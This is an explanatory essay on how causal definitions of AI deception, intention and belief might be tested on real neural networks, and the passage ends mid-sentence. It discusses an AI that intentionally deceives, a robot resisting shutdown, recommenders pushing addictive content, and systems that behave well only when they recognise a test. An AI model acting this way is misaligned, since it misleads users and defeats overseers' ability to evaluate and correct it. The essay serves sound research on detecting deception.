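# How safety definitions based on an AI's beliefs and intentions can be checked in a real neural network

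## What the definitions say and what they take for granted

Several groups of AI safety researchers have tried to define exactly what it would mean for an AI system to deceive the people who use it. Their definitions, which come from the mathematics of cause and effect, describe an agent by what it believes, what it wants, and a fixed list of variables through which its actions have consequences. A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and most other current AI, comes with no such description. It consists of many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until inputs lead to suitable outputs. To apply one of these definitions to a network, researchers must first decide what in the network or its behaviour should count as a belief or an intention.

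The same behavior can have very different causes, so looking only at what a system does is not enough, though it would be simpler. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that tosses two fair coins. One coin determines whether the program announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other determines whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. In a quarter of runs, the program announces a trade and a cover-up, which looks like a plan to deceive. But nothing in the program selects the cover-up for its effect on anyone, and that would still be true if the coins were weighted to make this pattern more common.

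False beliefs also do damage. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a pizza-delivery drone that has a harmless goal but a map that marks a highway as the customer's address. People often object that software has no goals or beliefs. Levine thinks this objection deserves an answer in the form of mathematical definitions of both words, precise enough to measure any system, including one that turns out to have neither.

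### Causal models and the agents in them

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that describe how each one depends on the others. Researchers usually draw it as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. Any randomness comes from background factors that the model doesn't explain. An assignment of values to all of these factors is called a *setting*, and once the setting is fixed, the equations determine the value of every variable.

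*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adds an agent to such a model by leaving some of the equations for the agent to choose. In the resulting *structural causal influence model*, some variables are decisions and others are utilities, numbers whose expected sum the agent tries to maximize. The equation the agent picks for a decision is its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses based on what it observes. Once the policy is in place, the influence model becomes an ordinary causal model, and we can calculate the agent's expected utility.

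Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate this with a recommender system. A user prefers comedy or drama (X), each with probability one half. The algorithm observes the preference and picks some content (D), which can be comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches (H) if the content matches the preference or is addictive. The algorithm's utility (U) is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. The whole graph has four arrows:

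X → D,  X → H,  D → H,  H → U

The arrow into D stands for information the algorithm has when it decides. There are two settings, one with a comedy lover and one with a drama lover. Two policies are optimal because both are certain to earn 1. One gives each user what that user likes, and the other gives everyone the addictive content.

An *intervention* is a change from outside that replaces the rule that sets a variable's value. Suppose someone replaces the equation for H so that the user watches only content that matches the preference. The addictive policy then earns nothing and the helpful one still earns 1, but the algorithm might not switch policies. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way, so the algorithm passes this test of agency if it would switch. A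 thermostat wired to a cooler instead of a heater carries on as before and fails. The thermostat and its designers, taken as one system, pass because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler.

Such an adaptive agent can be represented by a *policy oracle*, which maps each intervention on the environment to the policy the agent would then follow. The oracle is *robustly optimal* if it returns a best policy under every intervention. For the recommender, a robustly optimal oracle returns the helpful policy whenever addictive content no longer attracts users, and may return either of the two policies in the original model. A policy oracle contains much more information than a single policy because it covers every way the world might have worked, and the definitions of intention and belief rely heavily on it.

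### Intention as a comparison of two policies

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Ward and colleagues ask what Bob would do if one of these outcomes were certain to happen anyway. He would leave the garage alone if he were guaranteed the insurance money, but he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed. So he intended to get the money, and destroying the car was a side effect.

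The formal version compares the policy π that the agent chose with an alternative π′, drawn from a reference set of policies it could have followed. Take a set of variables Y that includes the outcome in question and, for each of them, a set of settings; W stands for these sets of settings taken together. The agent intends the outcome if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum U_{\,Y_{\pi\mid W}}\Big]$$

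and two minimality conditions hold. The left side is the utility the agent expects from π. The right side is the utility it would expect from π′ if the variables in Y took, in the settings in W, the values that π would have given them. When the right side is at least as large, securing those values was reason enough to prefer π.

The minimality conditions require that no smaller set of variables, and no smaller set of settings for any of them, makes the inequality true. Without the condition on variables, Bob would count as intending to lose the car, because guaranteeing both the money and the loss also makes him content to leave the garage alone. The condition on settings excludes outcomes that would have happened whatever the agent did. Ward and colleagues use sets of variables because people often act for several reasons at once. Someone may give to charity to help others, to look generous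 and to save tax, but keep the money if giving would achieve only one of these. Then all three are intended, but receiving the charity's newsletter, which also results from giving, is not.

This definition reworks an older one from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which has two steps. First, an agent intends to affect a variable if another action would become at least as good once the variable had the value that the chosen action gives it. Second, of the values the agent thinks possible for that variable, it intends to bring about the one with the highest expected utility. Ward and colleagues accept the idea behind the first step and reject the second. Suppose the recommender's user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, and that this counts as watching and gives the algorithm its highest possible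 utility. The algorithm can't make anyone fall asleep, yet under the older definition it intends "watch" in exactly those cases. It doesn't intend "watch" when its own content keeps the user watching, even though that is why it chose the content. The newer definition's minimal set of settings excludes the cases where the user falls asleep, because fixing H in them changes nothing. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that, under their definition, an agent intends only outcomes that its decision actually causes, according to the agent's own model.

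The dependence on the choice of variables remains, and probably no definition of this type could remove it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate it with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, a bystander who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If the model has only a variable for the death, the bystander intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that intention is "very much model dependent". It also depends on the reference set. In another example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both results. If the alternative is a second job at the same pay, which would please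 his parents, he intends only to impress her.

The same diagram can represent the world as it really works, the *objective model*, or the world as the agent believes it to be, the *subjective model*. Ward and colleagues illustrate the difference with an old philosophical example. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The pedestrian's death and the uncle's death are one event in the objective model but two in Louis's subjective model. He wanted only the uncle's death, so he did not intend the death he caused. Judging what an agent intended therefore requires its subjective model.

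*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which works from an earlier formulation by Ward and others, calls their definition of intent "behavioral rather than mentalistic". The inequality in the definition doesn't refer to conscious purposes, but it compares two expected utilities computed in a causal model, so an observer first needs the utilities and the model to calculate them.

### Belief, deception and honesty

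*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a test for belief that needs no such model of the agent's mind. A proposition φ is a statement about the values of variables, such as "X = strong". An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed φ to be false. The second condition excludes propositions that make no difference to how the agent acts. For example, a man who carries an umbrella in all weather acts as though he had seen rain coming, but he would act the same if he had seen a clear sky, so the test doesn't count him as believing either that it will rain or that it won't.

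Deception combines belief with intention. Agent S deceives agent T about φ if three things are true together:

- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T believes φ, and φ is false.
- S does not believe φ.

The last condition in the list is weaker than everyday usage suggests. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with the older search for language in apes, requires a deceiver to privately keep an accurate picture of the facts while misleading someone else. Shkolnikov requires an output that misrepresents what the system knows. An agent with no view about φ meets the last condition but neither of these requirements.

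Honesty has a more recent definition. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an AI that answers questions about the value of some variable Y. The answer y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if y is the value that the agent's subjective model makes most probable, given what the agent observes:

$$\Pr_{\text{subjective}}(Y=y\mid \text{observations})\;\ge\;\Pr_{\text{subjective}}(Y=\hat{y}\mid \text{observations})\quad\text{for every value }\hat{y}$$

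Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to call offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong and the referee repeats their call, he is honest but not truthful. A second referee has linesmen who are never wrong, but he is convinced that somebody has bribed them and rules against their report. He is also honest, but he is wrong because of his own bad model. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the environment, honest and truthful answers coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information.

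The definitions treat a question about Y as a request for the agent's best guess, though it could also be a request for a probability or an average. They assume that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. They also assume that the subjective and objective models contain the same variables, which excludes *ontology mismatch*, the case where two models of the same world use variables that do not correspond one to one. Without that assumption, it is hard to say what an honest answer would be, since the question might concern a variable for which the agent has no counterpart.

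### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues try out their definitions on a two-player game. This requires a causal model with several agents. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) supplies one by giving each player its own decisions and utilities. The signaller S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. S observes its own type and then defends or retreats. The target T sees the move, but not the type, and then attacks or holds back. T earns 1 for attacking a weak S or holding back against a strong one, and otherwise nothing. S earns 2 if T holds back. It also earns 1 for the action its type prefers, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak.

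Let T attack exactly when S retreats. The payoffs of S are then as follows.

| Policy of S | If strong (0.9) | If weak (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with "no attack" guaranteed when weak | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3.0 |

The other two policies do far worse. Always retreating yields 0.1, and defending only when weak yields 0.2. So S does best by always defending. T has no reason to change either, because an opponent who defends is still strong nine times in ten. Their policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by switching alone.

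To test whether S intends that T should not attack, we compare the policy S chose, always defending, with the alternative of being honest. Without any guarantee about T's action, honesty yields 2.8, which is worse than the 2.9 from always defending. If "no attack" is guaranteed when S is weak, honesty yields 3.0, which satisfies the inequality. Guaranteeing it when S is strong adds nothing, because an honest strong S defends and T does not attack anyway. The smallest set of settings that satisfies the inequality therefore contains only the one where S is weak, so S intends "no attack" when it is weak but not when it is strong.

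When S is weak and defends, T does not attack. T would also not attack if it observed that S was strong, but it would attack if it observed that S was weak. T therefore believes that S is strong, which is false in this setting.

The remaining requirement is that S does not believe "X = strong". S has seen that it is weak, and the behavioural test gives the right answer, but for a strange reason. S defends whatever it sees, so no observation of its type would have changed its action, and the second half of the test fails. It also fails for "X = weak". Sahbane and colleagues in fact write at this step that S "does not believe that X = weak", where their definition calls for "X = strong". Both statements are true by their test. S therefore has no belief about its type under the test, even though it has observed its type directly and its policy makes sense only in view of what it stands to lose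 when weak. It counts as a deceiver because the definition requires only the absence of a belief. Under the stricter requirement in *Lessons from a Chimp*, this evidence would not be enough to classify S as a deceiver.

One way to resolve this puzzle is to change the game. If T could never attack, S would do best to defend when strong and retreat when weak, and the same test would find that S believes whatever it has seen. The belief shows up in behaviour once it affects the action, so an observer who can make enough interventions may be able to detect it. The other way is to use the subjective model, as the definition of honesty does. An agent that is never mistaken about its observations gives probability 1 to "weak" when it has seen "weak", which removes the puzzle but requires someone to produce the subjective model.

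The subjective reading also has an odd consequence for T. T starts out 90% confident that S is strong. Since S defends in every case, T learns nothing from the move and stays 90% confident. S has only withheld the retreat by which an honest signaller would have revealed its weakness. This counts as deception only because the definition compares S with the honest policy, and one could reasonably call it concealment instead.

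### What the check needed to run

Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program. For each setting in turn, it checks whether S intends to cause T's decision, whether S and T believe φ, and whether φ is true. It reports deception as soon as all the conditions hold together in one setting, and because it leaves no setting out, it misses no deception that fits the definition.

They then used the program as a shield during training. The signaller, S, starts from a policy known to be safe and adopts a better-scoring one only if it passes the check. In the war game this produced the honest policy and lowered expected utility by 0.1. A rival method, which trains S with the arrow from its move to T's decision removed, did equally well there. It failed in a second game, where S could earn something only by influencing T's bet, so removing the arrow left S with nothing to learn from.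 The shield still found the best honest policy in that game. These results demonstrate the definition clearly, but the experimenters wrote both games themselves and could supply all the information the check needed.

| What the check consults | In the war game | For a trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and arrows | One type, two decisions, the utilities | Text in, text out, and millions of unlabelled intermediate values |
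| Equations | Written by the experimenters | Exact for the network's own arithmetic, absent for the world it acts on |
| Utilities | 2 for no attack, 1 for the preferred action | A training reward, which the network need not have adopted as its goal |
| The other player's policy | Attack exactly when S retreats | Whatever the users happen to do |
| A safe reference policy | The honest policy | None, unless someone already has an honest network |
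| The proposition φ | "X = strong" | Any claim, once someone has tied its terms to variables |
| Settings to enumerate | Two | Far too many to list |

The last row is the easiest to quantify. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts that are only 100 tokens long. Sahbane and colleagues expect that they would have to sample settings for larger problems, and a sample can miss the one setting in which the system deceives.

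The row on equations concerns variables such as "type of S" and "T's decision", which are the kind the definitions apply to. A network is in one sense a fully known causal model, since engineers can read every weight and trace every step of the computation. But its variables are *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, and none of them is labelled as one of the variables in the definitions.

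Every row assumes a policy oracle, which tells us how each player's policy would respond to a changed world. We need it to say what S would do if "no attack" were guaranteed, or what T would do if it had seen the type. In a small game, we can work out these responses by assuming that the players are optimal. Kenton and colleagues observe that a policy learned by reinforcement (trial and reward) is fixed once training ends and generally will not adapt to a change in what its actions do. By their definition, the training process is an agent and the finished network usually is not. Ward and colleagues reply that a language model does adapt, within a conversation, to what its prompt tells it about the situation.

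Researchers have responded to these gaps in four main ways, and they differ over which of the missing items they try to supply.

Some work relies on behaviour where it can. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's position that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. The tester still has to choose the variables and interventions, but may not need the network's utilities or its subjective model. Ward and colleagues offer a similar version of intention that replaces the inequality with an observable change in behaviour.

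Others hold that a belief requires some structure inside the agent that reflects the proposition. They search the activations for something that corresponds to X. Finding it would reveal part of the agent's subjective model, and could settle whether a signaller that always defends has registered that it is weak.

A different approach checks an action's consequences with a world model, a model that predicts what the AI's outputs would cause. Its proponents want one that people can trust because they obtained it separately from the AI. The variables and equations then come from outside the network, as they did in the war game, and the check doesn't depend on what the network believed the consequences would be.

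The remaining response is to stop defining safety by beliefs and intentions. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, does this in part. It defines deception as any signal from an AI system that leads the receiver to form false beliefs and to act in ways that benefit the system, whether or not anything in the system resembles an intention. Applying this definition still requires establishing what the receiver believes and what benefits the system. But the war game's signaller deceives T under this definition, whatever it believes about its own strength. Shkolnikov's pair of coins would also be deceptive if people believed the program's false reports and the program benefited from them.

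## The view that behaviour under intervention is enough

Some researchers think we can infer an AI system's intentions by changing its circumstances and seeing whether its behaviour changes. This is much as juries decide whether a defendant meant to cause harm. They don't look inside anyone's head, but go by what the defendant did and would have done had things been different.

Ward and colleagues' main definition of intention depends on an AI system's subjective model, which they concede is difficult to examine in real systems. A test of behaviour avoids this difficulty, and it works even on a commercial system whose weights are secret. It also gives a definite meaning to the cautious phrase, common in research papers, that a system acts "as if" it had some aim.

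There is also an argument in principle for this view. People fear a deceptive AI mostly for what it would do in circumstances that have not come up yet, and tests that vary the circumstances can measure this. If two systems would behave identically in every possible situation, it is hard to see how a difference in their intentions could matter to the people they affect.

### Telling an agent from a rock

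Kenton and colleagues use a criterion of agency that depends on how a system would adapt, not only on what it does. They explain why with the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe and blocks the water as well as a purpose-built plug. The rock would be no different if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change it on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

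In the worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Ice sends it the wrong way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and going left only 30%. If someone changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse starts going left once it has had enough trials to learn this. It also changes direction if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side.

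The mouse responds both to where the cheese is and to how its choice affects its position. To test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, Kenton and colleagues cut the link between its position and whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

Experiments of this kind can provably recover the whole diagram of a system, including which variables are decisions and which are utilities. The proof assumes that every agent knows about every intervention and responds optimally to it. It also assumes that an agent chooses among equally good policies by a fixed order, so that it doesn't switch between them without a reason. The experimenter also has to start with a suitable list of variables.

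### Guaranteeing an outcome

Ward and colleagues apply the same idea to intention. Take a policy oracle Γ that returns the policy π in an environment M. The tester picks something that π brings about, alters the environment so that it will happen whatever the agent does, and consults the oracle again. If the oracle now returns a different policy, the agent *behaviourally intended* the outcome:

$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M})\;\neq\;\Gamma\big(\mathcal{M}_{\,Y_{\pi\mid W}}\big)$$

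As in the subjective definition, Y is a set of variables and W specifies the settings in which the tester holds them at the values π would have given them. Both must again be as small as possible. The agent's utilities no longer appear.

In the war game, the signaller always defends. Once someone guarantees that the target will not attack a weak signaller, the signaller does better by being honest, so an optimal signaller switches to honesty. An observer who knew nothing about its payoffs could conclude from this switch that the signaller had been defending when weak in order to prevent an attack.

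The test also applies to intermediate steps. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee. To do this, it has to get beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off. If the beans were certain to arrive anyway, the robot would skip that step, so it intended to get them. The same reasoning applies to resisting shutdown, which is one reason safety researchers care about the definition.

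Their equivalence theorem says when this test agrees with the subjective definition. Assume that

1. the oracle is robustly optimal, and
2. it returns π in place of an alternative π′ only if π earns strictly more.

Then the agent behaviourally intends an outcome if and only if it subjectively intends it.

In the proof, $V(\cdot)$ is a policy's expected utility in the original environment and $V^{*}(\cdot)$ is its expected utility once the outcome is guaranteed. The guarantee only fixes what π would have caused anyway, so $V^{*}(\pi)=V(\pi)$.

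Suppose first that the oracle switches to some π′ when the outcome is guaranteed. Since the oracle is optimal, $V^{*}(\pi')\ge V^{*}(\pi)=V(\pi)$, which is the inequality in the subjective definition (provided π′ belongs to the reference set). Now suppose the inequality holds. If π′ is strictly better than π under the guarantee, π is no longer optimal, so the oracle must switch. If they are equally good, an optimal oracle could keep π, but the second assumption rules this out.

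Real systems could easily violate that second assumption. In the earlier example, the recommender earns 1 by showing everyone addictive content, while a policy of always showing comedy earns one half. If drama lovers are certain to watch whatever they see, always showing comedy also earns 1, so the recommender has no reason to prefer either policy. If it keeps showing addictive content, the behavioural test finds no intention, even though under the subjective definition it was trying to make drama lovers watch.

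The first assumption is much stronger, because the tester intervenes on the real environment, and an agent with false beliefs about it will not generally respond optimally to every change. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that, without optimality, their test may lead us to ascribe intentions to almost anything that adapts. They think the test becomes more appropriate the better we can model the system as a rational agent.

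### The coin and the banana

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to collect a coin, which in the standard version is always at the right end. Ward and colleagues reinterpret earlier experiments by Langosco, Shah and others, who trained agents on this game and then tested them with the coin directly in front of them. An agent trained on the standard version still carried on to the end of the level, so by the behavioural test it had not intended to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it, so by the same test it had intended to get the coin.

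Running on past the coin might, by itself, be the kind of indifference that the second assumption rules out. But the first agent also ignored coins placed elsewhere in the level, which is hard to explain if it wanted them. Ward and colleagues could not check every combination of outcomes, so they conclude only that getting the coin was not on its own a sufficient reason for the agent's behaviour.

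Ward and colleagues also tried the test in 2024 on GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, intervening by editing the prompt. In one example, a user who suspects a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 tells the user to call the emergency services and not to self-treat. When the prompt adds that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin, unless the user is allergic. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

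In another, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, it agreed that this was a good breakfast. If the user mentioned an apple, it went on hinting. They then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first asked about a fruit that monkeys like, and moved on to the banana once the user had said "monkey", as we would expect if getting the user to say "monkey" was a means to getting them to say "banana".

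The apple is a sensible control because it shows that GPT-4 did not stop hinting merely because a fruit was mentioned. But these were only demonstrations. Ward and colleagues give no sample sizes, and they judged for themselves whether a reply's meaning had changed.

### Agents that never plan

Some agents, called *model-free*, learn by trial and error which action to take in which situation, without a model that predicts what the action will cause. When such an agent acts, it more or less looks up what to do. It seems odd to say that it intends a result it cannot foresee.

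Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that model-free agents can act intentionally. People often act intentionally from habit, without deliberating, and the law does not usually excuse them for it. One legal definition of intent requires that the agent wants an outcome, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. For an RL agent, the reward is something like the want. Ashton and Franklin suggest that the other two conditions might also hold if training made an action more likely because it tended to produce the outcome.

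They admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, so they also offer a test based on failure. Under this test, an agent intends an effect if it would consider its action a failure without that effect. Many trained agents maintain an estimate of the reward still to come, and a drop in that estimate when the effect doesn't occur could count as disappointment. This idea is attractive, but it requires reading a quantity inside the agent, which a strict defender of the behavioural view wants to avoid.

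Ashton and Franklin reach a conclusion close to that of Kenton and colleagues, that we may be able to call a model-free agent intentional only when we consider it together with the environment that trained it. This limits how useful the equivalence theorem is for such agents. Ward and colleagues cite a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent which adapts almost optimally to interventions must encode an approximate causal model of its environment. So a supposedly model-free agent either has learned such a model during training or doesn't adapt well enough for the theorem to cover it.

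### Intention by degree

Real agents make mistakes, and a yes-or-no test treats a clumsy attempt as no attempt at all. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use a score instead. Let P be the probability that the agent's policy leads to some event, and compare it with the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve:

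$$\text{intention quotient}=\frac{P-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}$$

The denominator, the *scope of agency*, measures how much the agent could have influenced the event. If it is small, we can infer little from the quotient.

In their case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on an icy road, with a parked truck blocking the view. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, because by then hardly anything it did would have changed the outcome. So the program generated similar scenarios with different ice, visibility and pedestrian behaviour. With 21 scenarios, the quotient rose to about 0.85 and the scope of agency to about 0.5, enough to count as evidence of intention under the thresholds Cano Córdoba and colleagues had chosen. A second driving agent scored 0.53, and its case was still undecided after 100 scenarios. A third scored 0.14.

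The method requires an accurate model of the road, the car and the pedestrian, and it does not measure what the car believed. A car that never registered the pedestrian could score as high as one that aimed for him, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only incomplete evidence of intention.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour, compared with guessing at random. Suppose that the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right and that a mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese gives "towards" a probability of 0.8, and the score is the average gain in log probability over a coin toss:

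$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln 0.5\approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because the cheese's position predicts its behaviour equally well. A mouse scores zero for any goal it cannot affect.

This measure still depends on varying the circumstances. A mouse that always runs right scores zero here, because the cheese is on the right only half the time. If the cheese were always on the right, the same mouse would score 0.69. The first CoinRun agent was trained entirely in that kind of situation.

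A low score can also reflect a lack of skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means the model did that well, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks and could use a noisy measuring tool without limit. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block, then calculated how tall a tower it should have managed with that accuracy.

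Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, with 30 runs per task. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All eight measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then went ahead without them. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap. They point out that the score covers only the goal stated in the prompt. A model that scores low may still be very good at pursuing another goal it has learned, such as keeping its answers short.

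### How much change counts as a change

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran something closer to a larger version of the "monkey" test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, find its way through small mazes. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 of 100 runs.

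The drop from 100 to 17 is good evidence that the model mostly pursued the key as a means to an end. The remaining 17 are harder to interpret. In the maze without a door, three quarters of the model's moves off the best route were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, one could also say that it valued the key slightly for its own sake.

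Smaller effects can be pure noise. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that swapping the patient's gender in medical questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answers in 14.9% of 919 cases, while merely rephrasing a sentence changed them in 14.1%. Similarly, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that adding a neutral sentence partway through a model's reasoning changed its preferred move on a grid in 9.6% of 240 cases.

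A proper version of the ambulance test would therefore need many runs and a comparison with edits of similar length that contain no guarantee. Some effects can remain even with such a control, as Yang and colleagues found when they used one on a task where a model guesses people's occupations from their biographies. The model still showed a clear gender bias.

### The translation that became a refusal

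Ward and colleagues report one case in which their test gives a doubtful answer. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making something dangerous, and GPT-4 translated it into English. When Ward and colleagues added a sentence to the request in which the user named the dangerous item and claimed to already know how to make it, GPT-4 refused.

If we apply the test mechanically, we conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it, because GPT-4's behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues interpret this result in two ways.

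On the first reading, the added sentence changed what GPT-4 believed. It had been translating without connecting the instructions to the dangerous item, much as Louis failed to recognize his uncle, and it made the connection once the item was named. If so, it did not intend to teach the user anything dangerous. On the second reading, GPT-4 understood the text all along, and the sentence changed its goals, or at least how it weighed them. Its training had rewarded it both for being helpful and for avoiding harm, and the explicit mention of the item led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, it may well have intended to pass on the instructions the first time.

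Both readings predict a translation followed by a refusal, so we can't tell from the two replies which reading is correct. The added sentence was supposed to set only one variable, the user's knowledge, but it also named the item. Yang and colleagues argue that every edit to a prompt has this problem to some degree, because a variable can only be given to a language model in particular words, and those words have effects of their own.

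A defender of the behavioural view would ask for more experiments. One prompt could name the item without the user claiming to know about it, and another could include that claim but leave out the name. If the name alone produced a refusal, we would have no reason to think that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user. But we still would not know whether GPT-4 had worked out from the name what the text was about, or whether the name had only made it less willing to help.

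## The view that beliefs and intentions must be found inside the network

GPT-4's two replies could not show whether it had understood the French text from the start, but its activations during the translation might have. Some researchers therefore want to match each term in a definition of deception to something they can find in the network.

The main reason for this view is that a skilled deceiver may behave exactly like an honest system. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Thormann, 2026 draft) repeats Jermyn's (2022) warning that once AI systems are good enough at deceiving, we should stop trusting behavioural experiments whatever they show, because deception could explain any result. Testers can create only some of the situations a system could face, and a system that recognizes a test can behave well just for the test. These limits apply even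 if two systems that behave alike in every possible situation are equally safe.

An error can also look like deception if we judge only by behaviour. Thormann imagines a language model whose training text included forum posts claiming that there is a seahorse emoji, although there is none. The model represents the claim as true and convinces a user of it by repeating it and linking to one of the posts. It may even earn a good rating for citing a source. A definition based only on the effect on the user would count this as deception, even though the model was itself mistaken.

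Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a more practical reason to look inside the network. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings, and it is unclear whether it would want them. However, researchers can see and change any activation in a network and rerun it from the same starting point. They can't do this with a person, so methods designed for people ignore much of the available evidence.

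Philosophers argued about which evidence to allow long before language models existed. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes two versions of radical interpretation, which tries to work out someone's beliefs and desires from scratch. Donald Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour as evidence, while David Lewis's knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and had to "solve for the rest". Lewis's version was a thought experiment, but an AI company does have a complete physical description of its network.

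Many models write out reasoning before answering, but Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, doesn't expect to be able to rely on that reasoning as a substitute for finding beliefs and intentions inside the network. Lindsey (2026) explains why in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

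### From concepts to beliefs

To identify a network's beliefs and intentions, we need to know more than which concepts are active in it. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. It could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew which, we would still have to find out whether it was a goal, a prediction or a supposition. Philosophers call states such as belief and desire *propositional attitudes*, because each is an attitude towards a proposition. Chalmers calls the search for them in AI systems *propositional interpretability*.

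Many current tools find only concepts. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens as an improved way to read out the concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers. In the war game, the lens might find "attack" and "weak" in a signaller's network. This would be useful, but we would still not know whether the signaller believed that it was weak or was considering how a weak player would act.

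Chalmers also distinguishes beliefs that are active at a given moment from stored ones. A person can believe that Paris is the capital of France while asleep. In a network, active beliefs would be in the activations and stored ones in the weights, so someone who reads only the activations could miss a belief that a test never brings up. His long-term goal is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes, and he expects that at least partial progress is possible.

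### How to tie a variable to activations

In the most developed method, researchers write down a simple causal model of how a network might solve a task, then test whether the network works that way. The test requires an *alignment map*, a function that translates the network's activations into the variables of the simple model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines this map as a reversible function that re-expresses each layer's activations in new coordinates, with separate groups of coordinates standing for separate variables. Because the function is reversible, researchers can also change a variable and translate the change back into activations.

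The simple model is a *causal abstraction* of the network if interventions have matching effects in both. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write this as

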